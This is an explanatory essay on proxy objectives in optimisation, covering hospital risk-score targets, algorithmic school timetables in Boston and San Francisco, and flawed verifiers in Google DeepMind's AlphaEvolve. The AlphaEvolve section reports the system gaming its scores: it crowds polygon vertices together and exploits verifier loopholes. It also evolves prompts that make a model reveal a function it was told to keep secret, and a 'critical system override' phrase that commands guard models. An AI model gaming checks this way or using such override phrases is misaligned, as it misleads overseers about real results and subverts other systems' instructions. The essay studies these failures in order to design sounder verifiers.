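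Predicting illness instead of cost leaves one objection unanswered, because the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones who would benefit most from extra care. The phone company had the same problem, since the customers most likely to leave were not the ones a discount would keep. A patient with advanced cancer may be very ill but gain little from a care coordinator, while someone with badly controlled diabetes may be less ill but avoid a hospital stay because a nurse calls every week.

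Obermeyer and colleagues say that health systems want to find the patients who will benefit most, which requires estimating how much the programme would change each patient's outcome. Health systems avoid this difficult estimate by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most, which turns a causal question into a prediction question. *Predictive vs causal targeting of social interventions* gives reason to doubt that assumption. It examined randomised trials in several areas of policy and found that predicted risk was at best a noisy proxy for the effect of the intervention.

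So the comparison of targets cannot show which patients a hospital ought to choose. It does support the narrower criticism that a hospital that had already decided to give places to the neediest patients should not have ranked them by cost. As with the phone company's discounts, measuring benefit would require a randomly chosen group that received no places. This is less harsh than it sounds, because there are not enough places for everyone anyway. *Predictive vs causal targeting of social interventions* proposes compromises that give most of the help to high-risk people while randomising enough cases to learn who benefits.

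### Target choice in 2025 and 2026

Some health systems have moved away from predicting total cost. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at UC Davis Health in California that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. This target is close to avoidable cost but leaves out prices. The team considered 215 possible inputs and kept 31, and spent two years on a nine-step framework for reducing bias. The outcome was settled before that process because managers needed to reduce unplanned visits, although the team did examine hospital stays and emergency visits separately.

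Even with the new target, the model was less accurate for some groups. Among 114,311 patients, it underestimated the risk of hospitalisation for African American, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and multiracial patients relative to White patients. It also underestimated the risk for people in poorer neighbourhoods. But because the model was predicting the event the hospital wanted to prevent, a calibration test could catch this fault, and the team could then plan around it.

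Official guidance is less specific. Gupta and colleagues match their steps to five principles from US health agencies: equity throughout a model's life, transparency, engagement with patients and communities, attention to fairness trade-offs, and accountability. In their summary, the principles do not specify what a hospital's score should predict.

Researchers have tried to make the choice of target testable. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) introduced a measure called AEquity and applied it to the three targets that Obermeyer and colleagues had compared. AEquity identified the least biased target using only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. A team could run such a check before building a model, but it compares only the targets that someone has thought to list, and a hospital would have to decide separately whether the least biased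 one suits its programme.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) also argues that the review should happen earlier. According to the paper, a conventional validity check would have approved cost because it is reliable and well measured, and an ethical review may miss the problem if it starts after a model has been trained. The paper proposes testing whether the proxy is adequate across groups with unequal access to care.

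Other researchers worry more about the methods used to correct bias. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, examined seven controversial medical algorithms and found that popular ways of making them fairer can leave patients of every racial group worse off. They favor judging an algorithm by its effects on patients and stating the trade-offs. *From bedside to bench* (2026) also warns that some modelling strategies meant to reduce inequality have increased it. It suggests that hospitals may sometimes do better to leave the model unchanged and either set different cutoffs for different groups or monitor who gets care.

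## School timetables in Boston and San Francisco: one optimised plan rejected, one adopted

Unlike a hospital risk score, which ranks patients by a single quantity, a school timetable has to serve several aims at once, so somebody must decide how much of one aim to give up for another. In 2017 Boston's public schools used an algorithm to choose new start times across the city, and dropped the plan about two weeks after publishing it. In 2021 San Francisco adopted new start times that it had chosen with help from two of the researchers who had worked on Boston's plan, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

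### How Boston set up the problem

School districts stagger start times to save on buses. A bus that drops children at one school for 7:30 can serve a second school at 8:30 and a third at 9:30, so changing one school's start time can leave another without a bus. Transport took more than 10% of Boston's $1 billion school budget, and most start times dated from 1990. About 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers.

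*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes how the MIT team began with Boston's bus routes. Their program assigned children to stops, linked the stops into trips and drew up several sets of trips for each school. Because the best routes for one school may not suit the rest, it then picked the combination that let the city reuse the most buses. Its routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the hand-drawn routes. In the first year, the district took 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

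Choosing start times was harder, because changing them changes the bus routes, and there are too many combinations to draw routes for each one. The researchers therefore used a proxy for transport cost. For each pair of schools, and each pair of start times they might have, the program estimated how easily one bus could serve both schools. Adding up these estimates gives a rough cost for any timetable without drawing its routes.

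Transport was only one of the aims. A consultation that the district began in 2016 suggested four: more high-school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education students, and bus savings to spend in classrooms. The district also wanted to share the benefits fairly. The researchers joined the goals in one objective function, a weighted average:

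Total cost(t) = w₁C₁(t) + w₂C₂(t) + … + wₙCₙ(t)

Here, t is a complete list of start times, C₁(t) is how badly that list does on the first goal, and w₁ is the importance that officials attach to that goal. The best timetable therefore has the lowest total. Each C adds up penalties for single schools, such as a high school starting at 7:30, and for pairs of schools, such as two that cannot share a bus. The algorithm starts with a timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the timetable stops improving.

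The district had also surveyed families and staff about their preferred start times. Most favoured a time between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. They concluded that a district could not satisfy individual preferences and should pursue the broad goals on which people agreed. Their conclusion was reasonable given the cost, but it meant giving up the measure closest to how families would judge the timetable.

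### Sixteen days in December

The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district chose a timetable that did very well on its goals. The share of high-school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The district expected to move up to $18 million into classrooms. The plan also looked fairer. Law professor Ellen Goodman reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that about 54% of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, the slot parents like best. Under the old timetable, only 39% of white students, the best-placed group, started in that slot.

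*5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that the Boston School Committee approved the reform on 6 December 2017. The committee voted unanimously for a policy that listed the criteria future timetables should optimise. Families learned the times for their own schools only the following night.

Boston's plan would have changed 84% of start times. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* counted 17 schools that would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later. At the Mendell Elementary School, the day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10. A petition against the plan eventually drew more than 8,000 signatures. On 22 December the district shelved the new times but kept the new bus routes.

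### What the goals left out

None of the four goals concerned how far a school's start time would move. A school moved to 7:15 counted the same toward those goals whether it had previously started at 7:30 or 9:30, although the difference mattered a great deal to a family that had arranged jobs and childcare around a 9:30 start.

The goals also included the district's costs but not the parents'. Ending school at 1:55 saves the district money on buses if a driver can then fit in another run, but working parents have to buy more after-school care. One Mendell father told WBUR that this could cost thousands of dollars. Some families with children at different schools would also have had to juggle as many as three bus schedules.

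Boston's timetable met the goals set for it. It did not exploit a misspecified score, as some search systems do when they produce solutions that their designers find absurd. The researchers could also have included more goals, because the formula can penalise the start time of a single school or the combination of start times at a pair of schools. The first kind of penalty could cover the size of a school's change, and the second could cover the gap between two siblings' start times. Bertsimas and colleagues say that the protesting families' concerns were legitimate and could become objectives in the model.

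Including the size of the changes would still have required a decision about how to measure it. Suppose one timetable moves ten schools by 12 minutes each, and another moves one school by 120 minutes and leaves the other nine unchanged. The average change is 12 minutes in both. If the formula sums the squared changes, the first timetable scores 1,440 and the second 14,400, so the formula would strongly favour the first. A constraint that no school may move by more than an hour would rule out the second.

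The Henderson School in Dorchester shows why the choice between an objective and a constraint matters. It teaches children from pre-kindergarten through high school, many of them with serious medical needs. High schools were supposed to start later, and the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, yet the plan moved the Henderson's start from 8:30 to 7:15. WBUR suggests that trying to save money on buses may have pushed some schools into earlier slots. A weighted average allows such trade-offs, but entering the district's promise as a constraint would have prevented the Henderson's earlier start.

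### Why the plan failed

The plan's defenders thought it was a good plan, badly explained. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls that he first took the other side and co-signed a newspaper article blaming the city's political process for the timetable. The article ran on the day the district gave in. The MIT team later showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where about 15% of families were white. Ito came to believe that people would have agreed the new timetable was better overall if they had understood the goals. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, had made a similar case at the protest meeting. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reports his figures, which showed that 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black pupils and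 27% of Latino pupils.

This defence is right about the old timetable, but it doesn't account for all the opposition. Goodman notes that two civil-rights groups, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights, also opposed the plan, because poorer households have less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust. The district's fairness figures compared how each group would fare under the new timetable but left out the burden of changing to it. Many of the angry parents also understood the main goal, so a better explanation of it would not have covered their childcare costs. They told WBUR that they supported later high-school starts but did not see why their own children's start times had to change so much.

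Other objections concerned how the district had treated people. *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, a Boston Education Justice Alliance statement published by the Boston Teachers Union, attacked the lack of transparency and the prospect of four-year-olds starting school at 7:15. It called equity and cost savings "excuses" and asked the district to start from respect for families. A father whose three-year-old attends the Henderson and travels with a nurse and a feeding tube complained to WBUR that the district announces major changes and then does "damage control". The district's advice on coping with the new times included after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but no offer to reconsider any school's start time.

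Goodman blames the political process. The district had consulted about 10,000 people and held 17 community meetings, but it had not shown families how the changes would affect their own schedules or let them experiment with the model. She argues that if people had seen a trial version, they might have chosen stability over change, at some cost to equity. She also wanted families to be able to contest a result and see how a change for one school would affect the others.

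Goodman's explanation seems the strongest, because it also explains why the goals were incomplete. Families approved broad aims before they could see a timetable, and it became clear only afterwards that it mattered how far their school's start time moved. Simon's architect also discovers requirements by working on a design, but Boston published its first full draft as the decision. Still, a better process might not have saved the plan. Goodman allows that too many families may have found the change unacceptable however the district explained it. In The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018), David Scharfenberg called the dispute a "fundamentally human conflict" and thought the algorithm had, if anything, made it worse by making the choices stark.

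### Good plans that an optimiser will not return

Boston might not have found an acceptable timetable by adjusting the weights on its existing goals, for a reason Brill (1979) gave in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*. Planners usually discard any plan that is "inferior", meaning that another plan is at least as good on every goal in the model and better on one. Brill pointed out that when a model omits something important, the best plan may be among those discarded.

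A small invented example shows how this can happen.

| Timetable | Bus costs | Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | Largest change at any school |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 15% | 135 minutes |
| B | $101 million | 17% | 40 minutes |

If the model contains only the two middle columns, timetable B is inferior because it costs more and leaves more children finishing late. A therefore scores better whatever positive weights an official chooses, and the official never sees B. Yet most families would probably prefer B, and the district might be willing to pay an extra 1% to avoid a backlash.

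If somebody thinks of the last column, they can add it to the model, but Brill's proposal was for cases where nobody has thought of it yet. He wanted planners to use optimisers to generate alternatives and prompt people's creativity, instead of looking for "the answer". In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) developed a method called "hop, skip and jump" and illustrated it with a land-use problem. The program first finds the best solution, then looks for one that is as different as possible but scores nearly as well. It repeats this search to build up a small set. Solutions with nearly the same score can differ drastically in other ways, and some may be much better on matters that the model omits.

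The loss in score may also be too small to mean anything. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), which applies the idea to electricity grids, notes that many solutions can differ in score by much less than the uncertainty in the problem. Boston's transport cost was an estimate, so a 1% gap between two timetables might have disappeared once the buses ran in winter traffic.

The alternatives have to be substantially different. *MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990) reports experimental evidence that people working with machines make better decisions when they see a few different options than when they see a set of similar ones. Varying the weights slightly tends to produce similar options.

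### San Francisco's tick-box timetable

San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help in December 2020. A California law, Senate Bill 328, required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30, and the district had until the summer of 2022 to comply. Its 133 schools had more than 50,000 students and used 18 or 19 different start times.

For the San Francisco project, described in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026), the researchers deliberately used a cruder estimate of bus costs than in Boston. Delarue told UVA Darden, the business school where he teaches, that they wanted timetables that were "good enough" and would not greatly exceed the bus budget. The simpler model produced a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes for the Boston model. The researchers used it to narrow more than a septillion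 possibilities to a few thousand reasonable ones. They then built a Google spreadsheet tool in which officials ticked boxes to add constraints and saw the best timetables that met them.

By April 2021 the district had settled on three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. The 50-minute gaps let one bus serve three schools each morning. Many neighbouring elementary schools also finished at the same time so that their teachers could train together, an aim that a model of bus costs would not have included.

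Limiting the choice to three start times probably made little difference to the result. In their work on Boston, Bertsimas and colleagues had tested this on an artificial district and found that allowing many start times in the middle of the morning improved on the best three-time plan by only 1–2%. San Francisco saved nearly $5.5 million a year, more than the $3 million the district had forecast.

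### Two teams waiting for each other

In the abstract of a talk on the project, Lian described a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" in which policymakers and researchers each need the other's results before they can make progress. Policymakers know what they want from a timetable but cannot compute one, while researchers can compute one but don't know enough about the district to choose the goals.

Delarue and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of two such teams. They found that when the teams have different expertise and a shared goal, their dependence on each other creates bottlenecks, and that reducing this dependence helps more than making either team more productive. They advise investing in better interactive tools before faster algorithms.

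An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose officials need to see 20 timetables before they know what they want. They spend an hour studying each one, then wait two working days (16 hours) for the researchers to set up the next run, which takes 30 minutes to compute. The process would take 350 working hours, or about 44 days. An algorithm that finishes in 30 seconds would save less than 10 hours. A tool that lets officials set up the runs themselves would cut the total to 30 hours, even with the slow algorithm.

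The choice between tools and algorithms is less stark than the advice suggests. The spreadsheet was useful partly because the algorithm behind it was fast, since few officials would tick a box and then wait half an hour for the result. San Francisco gave up some precision to get that speed. Once an algorithm is accurate enough for the decision, letting people try more options may be worth more than further accuracy.

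Language models could take over the researchers' side of the exchange. Drossman and colleagues tested this on a small version of the San Francisco problem, with 10 schools and three start times, which allows 59,049 possible timetables. Other language models played the principals, parents and officials. Each had a hidden formula for scoring timetables but described its preferences in ordinary language. The system found its user's highest-scoring timetable 65% of the time in conversation, but only 17% of the time in a single exchange, even when the simulated user tried to explain everything at the start.

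That supports the case for showing people drafts, but real parents' preferences are harder to learn than the fixed formula used for a simulated parent, because real parents may change their minds. The test also served one person at a time, and Boston's problem was that thousands of people wanted different things.

### What else differed between the cities

San Francisco adopted its timetable, which *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes as the first optimisation-based change to school start times in the United States. It is hard to know how much the tool contributed to this outcome, because the two cities differed in several other ways.

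The state law prevented San Francisco from keeping its old timetable. The law did not cover elementary schools, but they shared buses with schools that it did cover. When parents in Boston protested, by contrast, the district could drop the plan and return to the familiar times.

The pandemic also helped San Francisco adopt its plan. The district's announcement of the new times (SFUSD, 2021) notes that schools had not used their pre-pandemic schedules for over a year and that most had changed their hours twice since. Families had to rebuild their routines anyway, and Delarue called this a chance to start with "a clean slate". In Boston, the new times would have disrupted routines that were working.

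San Francisco's school district announced the times in late May for a school year that began in mid-August, while Boston's families had about nine months' notice. Longer notice therefore does not explain why San Francisco adopted its plan and Boston rejected its plan.

San Francisco's changes were smaller than Boston's. Of the 127 schools that SFUSD's figures cover, 48 kept their old time and only 15 moved by an hour or more. Boston's plan moved 22 schools by at least two hours. San Francisco officials may have used the tool to avoid large changes, or the city's old times may have been closer to the new ones. Either way, most families there did not face the kind of change that had caused the most anger in Boston.

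It is also unclear how much families in San Francisco took part. Drossman and colleagues list parents and principals among the users of the city's interactive tools, but the accounts by UVA Darden and by Delarue and colleagues describe policymakers using them. Boston's critics had wanted families to be able to test the model themselves.

When the district surveyed elementary and K-8 families and staff about the new times in the spring of 2022, the responses were modestly favourable. UVA Darden reports that a majority seemed to approve. In *Surprise?*, a student poster on the survey, Patel (2023) counted 6,304 responses and found an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Adjusting for groups that had responded less often barely changed the average. Delarue and colleagues put the survey at about 27,000 people, which is probably the number invited.

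Satisfaction depended heavily on whether people got the time they wanted. Parents whose school had their first choice averaged 4.09, those with their second choice 2.73 and those with their third 1.84. African American respondents averaged 2.98 and Asian respondents 3.41. So the disagreements that Boston's survey had found also existed in San Francisco, and the new process did not remove them. The survey came after the change, with no earlier one for comparison, so it cannot show whether people liked the new times better than the old.

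### Drawing school zones with the people affected

San Francisco has since faced a harder version of the problem. In 2020, its school board decided to replace citywide choice of elementary school with zones, letting families choose among several schools within each zone. Stanford Impact Labs' *Open Question* lists the board's three priorities as diverse classrooms, predictable places and schools close to home. The board approved the policy without drawing the zone boundaries and planned to use it from the 2026–27 school year.

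*Optimization Meets Participation* describes how Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo worked on the boundaries with district staff. They first asked staff what constraints the zones had to meet, such as similar numbers of students and similar shares of poorer families. A program then searched for maps that met those constraints. Staff looked at the maps and tightened or loosened the constraints, and the program searched again. The researchers also built a tool that uses language models to help people take part in this cycle.

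When they entered all the district's ideal constraints, including exact racial balance between zones, no possible map met them. People therefore had to discuss which constraints to relax, and by how much. Few could have answered that in advance, because the right tolerance for racial imbalance depends on how much a stricter one would compromise other goals. Boston's weighted average could not have prompted such a discussion, because it always produces a timetable and settles conflicts between goals through the weights, where few people will notice them.

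A map that meets every constraint may still not produce the schools people want. Families choose among the schools in their zone, so a zone with a balanced mix of children can contain very unbalanced schools. Predicting those choices while drawing the boundaries made the problem too large to solve. Yahyazadeh Jeloudar and colleagues therefore generated many maps using the balance of each zone as a proxy for the balance of its schools, then simulated which schools families would choose under each map.

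Larger zones generally did better on diversity. Only the maps with six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved students in them. Smaller zones kept children closer to home, and a map with 18 zones substantially raised the share of students who would attend a school within half a mile.

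## AlphaEvolve: a search system that exploits gaps in the problem it is given

Unlike Boston's timetable program, which met its goals as its designers expected, Google DeepMind's search system AlphaEvolve has sometimes met its goals in ways nobody intended. In one case, it produced a polygon whose corners lay almost on top of each other. Its users were mathematicians who could usually tell a real solution from a fake one, so they caught many of these gaps in the problems they had set and could explain exactly what had gone wrong.

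### How the search works

AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of computer programs, each an attempt at the same problem. A language model receives some of the better programs, along with any advice from the user, and writes altered versions. A program called the *verifier* runs each new version and gives it a numerical score. The best versions go on to the next round. The user normally writes the verifier, which is the objective function written as code.

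One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to pack 11 unit cubes into the smallest possible larger cube. AlphaEvolve tries to minimize a score, which is the width of the larger cube plus a penalty for any overlap between the small ones. The penalty has to be steep enough that overlap never lowers the score. AlphaEvolve got the width down to 2.895, from a previous record of 2.912.

Most of the programs are search methods that each get a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow request to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. This makes the system powerful, and it probably also explains why it is so good at finding flaws in a verifier, since only one trial has to hit a flaw.

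Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematicians Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one result in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two, often outside its own fields. Setting up a problem took a few hours at most, and much of the skill went into the verifier.

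### The polygon with crowded corners

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon (one without dents) has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it.

Computers usually store distances as rounded decimals, so two distances that are equal in theory may differ in the last digits. The team's first verifier therefore treated distances as equal if they were extremely close. The search then produced degenerate figures, in which many vertices were in practically the same place.

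An invented example shows why that works. Replacing each corner of a triangle with four vertices, spaced a billionth of a unit apart along a slight curve, gives a convex polygon that still looks like a triangle. From any vertex at one corner, the distances to the four vertices at the next corner differ by at most three billionths. If the verifier tolerates differences of up to a millionth, all 12 vertices pass and Erdős's question appears to be settled.

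Georgiev and colleagues fixed the score by penalizing crowded vertices. They scaled every polygon to the same overall size, found the four most nearly equal distances from each vertex, and measured how much these differed from their average. They then divided that error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If the shortest side is a thousandth of the polygon's width, this multiplies the error by a million. With the new score, the search found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance, which mathematicians already knew to be possible. It found none with four, so the apparent breakthrough became a negative result.

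### Other flaws in the verifiers

The first problem the team attempted had gone wrong in a similar way. The team asked for a function that did well on a measure involving areas, and the verifier estimated those areas numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that made the estimate inaccurate and got an impossibly high score. In hindsight, the team would have allowed only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, a restriction that worked well on several related problems.

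In a problem about networks, the fault lay in the verifier's reasoning rather than in rounding or estimation. The problem asks how few triangles (three points all joined to each other) a network can have, given the share of possible links that are present. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved that the answer is a particular curve, and the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. The system proposed 100 networks, and the verifier plotted each as a point, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. The search soon produced a smaller area than the one under Razborov's curve, even though no real network can fall below that curve.

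But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two real networks can pass below it. A network with half of the possible links can have no triangles, while one with two-thirds must have at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. The straight line between these two points gives 13.3% when 60% of the links are present, but the true minimum there is 14.2%. The search chose networks at the ends of the bulges and so got credit for networks that cannot exist.

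The repair relied on two facts: the minimum never falls as links are added, and it never rises by more than three times the increase in links. From each network, the verifier now drew a flat line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and it counted only the area beneath all of these lines. For the two networks above, that gives 22.2% at the 60% mark. This is too high, but the search could lower it only by supplying a real network in between. The search then converged on the correct curve.

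In both of these problems, an impossible score revealed the flaw. A flaw is harder to notice when the scores it produces are good but possible. One of the team's problems, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns covering a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while following a rule about which squares stay uncovered. The prompt asked for a method that works on grids of every size, but the verifier tested only sizes that are perfect squares, such as 36 by 36. AlphaEvolve found methods that were optimal for those sizes. When the team ran one of them on every size, its results on the other sizes were inconsistent, but anyone who had looked only at the score would have thought the general problem was solved.

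### When the verifier includes a language model

Two further experiments used cheap language models as part of the scoring. In one, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, and could pay to ask simple questions of a model that knew it. The model was instructed never to reveal the function. Eventually, the programs found ways of phrasing questions that made the model begin its reply by stating the function, and the best programs were the ones that got it to do this fastest. The team then limited the model's answers to "yes" and "no". This stopped it from stating the function, but the cheap model often answered wrongly, and the resulting programs were less reliable than the team had hoped.

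The other experiment used a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes/no questions. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that in theory always wins $110. The strategy averaged only $83 in the tests because the cheap models playing the guards made mistakes on questions of the form "If I were to ask you whether…, would you say yes?"

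Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later versions ignored the puzzle's rules. The winning version announced a "critical system override", told the guard to answer truthfully from then on, and averaged the full $110. This does not solve the puzzle, because a guard who always lies would go on lying. But the verifier measured money won from those particular models, and the trick won more than the correct solution.

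### Building a verifier that is harder to fool

Most of the repairs aimed to make any error in the score count against the candidate. The network problem is the clearest example, and the team's version of the "moving sofa" problem is another. The goal there is to find the largest object that can get through a corridor with two turns in different directions. The verifier counted only the parts of the object that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, only slightly below the team's best estimate of 1.84.

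Exact arithmetic also helps, but it is slower and so allows fewer trials. For one problem, the team compared a verifier that used exact fractions with a faster one that used rounded decimals and was known to be exploitable. One compromise is to search with a fast check and confirm the best results with a stricter one. The team did something like this in several problems. For example, they computed the area of overlapping triangles with a geometry library, then computed it again by sampling points.

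A surprising score can come from a mistaken expectation rather than a faulty verifier. In a problem about polynomials, the team thought it knew which pairs of constants made a certain inequality true, and it used AlphaEvolve to look for polynomials that would rule out all the others. Some of the pairs it expected to rule out survived. For polynomials of degree five, one constant could apparently go as low as about 0.543, not 0.6 as the team had expected. The team had made a mistake in deriving its limit, which required five real roots of equal size. The problem also says that the roots add up to zero, and five numbers that each equal either *a* or −*a* cannot do that unless all are zero. Another mathematician later proved the corrected inequality. If the team had assumed that the search was exploiting a loophole, it might have changed a verifier that was correct.

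### What advice in the prompt changed

A sound verifier was not enough to get good results. Georgiev and colleagues found that advice in the prompt made a large difference, even though it did not change the options or the scoring.

| Task | Without the advice | Advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a long sequence of +1s and −1s that stays balanced in a certain sense | 200 terms | Try sequences with a multiplicative pattern | 380 terms |
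| Lower a constant that describes how efficiently a set's differences cover the whole numbers | No improvement on 2.6571 | Working code for a known construction | 2.6390 |

The first result is still far from the best possible sequence, which has 1,160 terms. In another problem, the only advice was that a smaller set of a certain size existed. With that advice, AlphaEvolve got near that size almost at once, after failing to do so before. For a puzzle about placing points on a 64-by-64 grid without forming an isosceles triangle, the team suggested that good solutions are nearly symmetrical and keep most points near the edge. After a few days, the search found a 112-point solution, which other researchers had sought for months.

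The team reports that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" for users who were experts in the problem. This observation comes from experience, not a controlled comparison, and experts may also have written better verifiers. Expertise still seems to help, because several pairs of runs were similar except for the hints. Quanta Magazine adds that encouraging prompts also seemed to help, though the team could not explain why.

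Advice can also narrow a search too much. On their first problem, the team forced AlphaEvolve to use a fixed set of transformations they had devised, and they blamed this for part of the poor result.

### Why a partial score can make things worse

The first verifier rewarded equal distances and ignored the spacing of the vertices, so the search crowded the polygon's vertices together to make the distances equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed this kind of trade-off mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

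Suppose a budget of 10 units is split between two goods, *a* and *b*, and their true value to someone is √*a* + √*b*. The stated score counts only √*a*. An optimiser starts with 2 units of *a* and 8 of *b*, and shifts units from *b* to *a*.

| *a* | *b* | Stated score, √*a* | True value, √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

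The stated score rises with every step in the table. The true value rises at first, because *a* was scarce to begin with, and then falls below its starting point. The last step is the most wasteful, because moving the final unit of budget from *b* to *a* adds 0.16 to the stated score but takes 1.00 off the value of *b*. A short trial that stopped with 5 units on each would have made the score look sound.

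The theorem covers any number of attributes, each with a lowest possible level. The stated score is continuous, depends on only some of the attributes, and goes up whenever one of those goes up. If the optimiser's improvements settle at some final outcome, every attribute that the score leaves out will be at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the score further, so it would not have settled.

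This depends on the attributes competing for the same resources and on the optimiser being able to trade them freely. If *a* and *b* had to be equal, maximising *a* would lead to 5 and 5, the best outcome. If a rule capped *a* at 6, the true value would end at 4.45, still better than at the start.

The theorem also does not guarantee a bad final outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that optimisation may never settle, and that it need not cause harm even if it does. If *b* could not fall below 3, the optimiser would stop at 7 and 3 with a true value of 4.38. The harm depends on how low the omitted thing can fall and how much people need it. The goals in Boston's plan left out how far each school's start time would move, and some of the changes were very large.

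The theorem also doesn't explain every exploit. The team's first verifier for the area problem was designed to compute the right quantity but computed it badly, so the fault was in measurement rather than omission.

A score can also fail by rewarding something besides the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies scores that give a little credit for a step toward the goal. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and each round trip takes 1,000 minutes, for an average of 0.1 points a minute. If it also earns 0.2 points for every minute at the loading dock, its best policy is to stay there and never deliver anything, even though a delivery is worth 500 times as much as a minute at the dock. This is a hazard for systems like AlphaEvolve because partial credit often helps them. In a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, the search did better with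 a score that measured how far each pair was from touching than it would have with a count of touching pairs.

### Noisy estimates of the right goal

An optimised plan may also disappoint even when its goal is well stated. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to fall short of that estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select one that is too high by chance.

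Suppose ten options are equally good, with a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.54 on average, so the chosen option will seem better than it is by that amount. With three options the figure is 0.85, and with 1,000 it is 3.24. The effect is weaker if the options' true values differ, and it shrinks as the gap between them widens. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007, but this pattern remained.

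Their remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. If true values vary between options about as much as the errors do, an estimate 1.54 above average should come down by half, to 0.77 above average. If the options are known to be equally good, it should come down to the average.

Neither this adjustment nor more accurate data would help with the two goods, because nothing in that example is uncertain. Measuring √10 again gives 3.16 every time. A fresh, independent estimate of the winning option exposes the optimiser's curse, but people can discover an omitted good only by measuring something the score left out. The crowded polygon is a similar case, because it would have passed the first verifier however many times the team ran it.

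### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematicians can reduce the risk of a faulty verifier by writing a statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. Epoch AI, which runs mathematics benchmarks, requires Lean proofs for its set of Erdős problems, partly because checks on constructed objects can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written, and the statement may misrepresent the intended problem.

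In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Erdős Problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic. Aristotle proved the statement in Lean within hours. Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion on a forum for Lean users, whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

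His caution was justified, although the gap came from Erdős himself, who had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the statement follows from a known result called Brown's criterion, as Tao explains in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Aristotle's proof was valid, but it answered an easier question than the one mathematicians cared about. It was still useful because nobody had noticed the omission until then.

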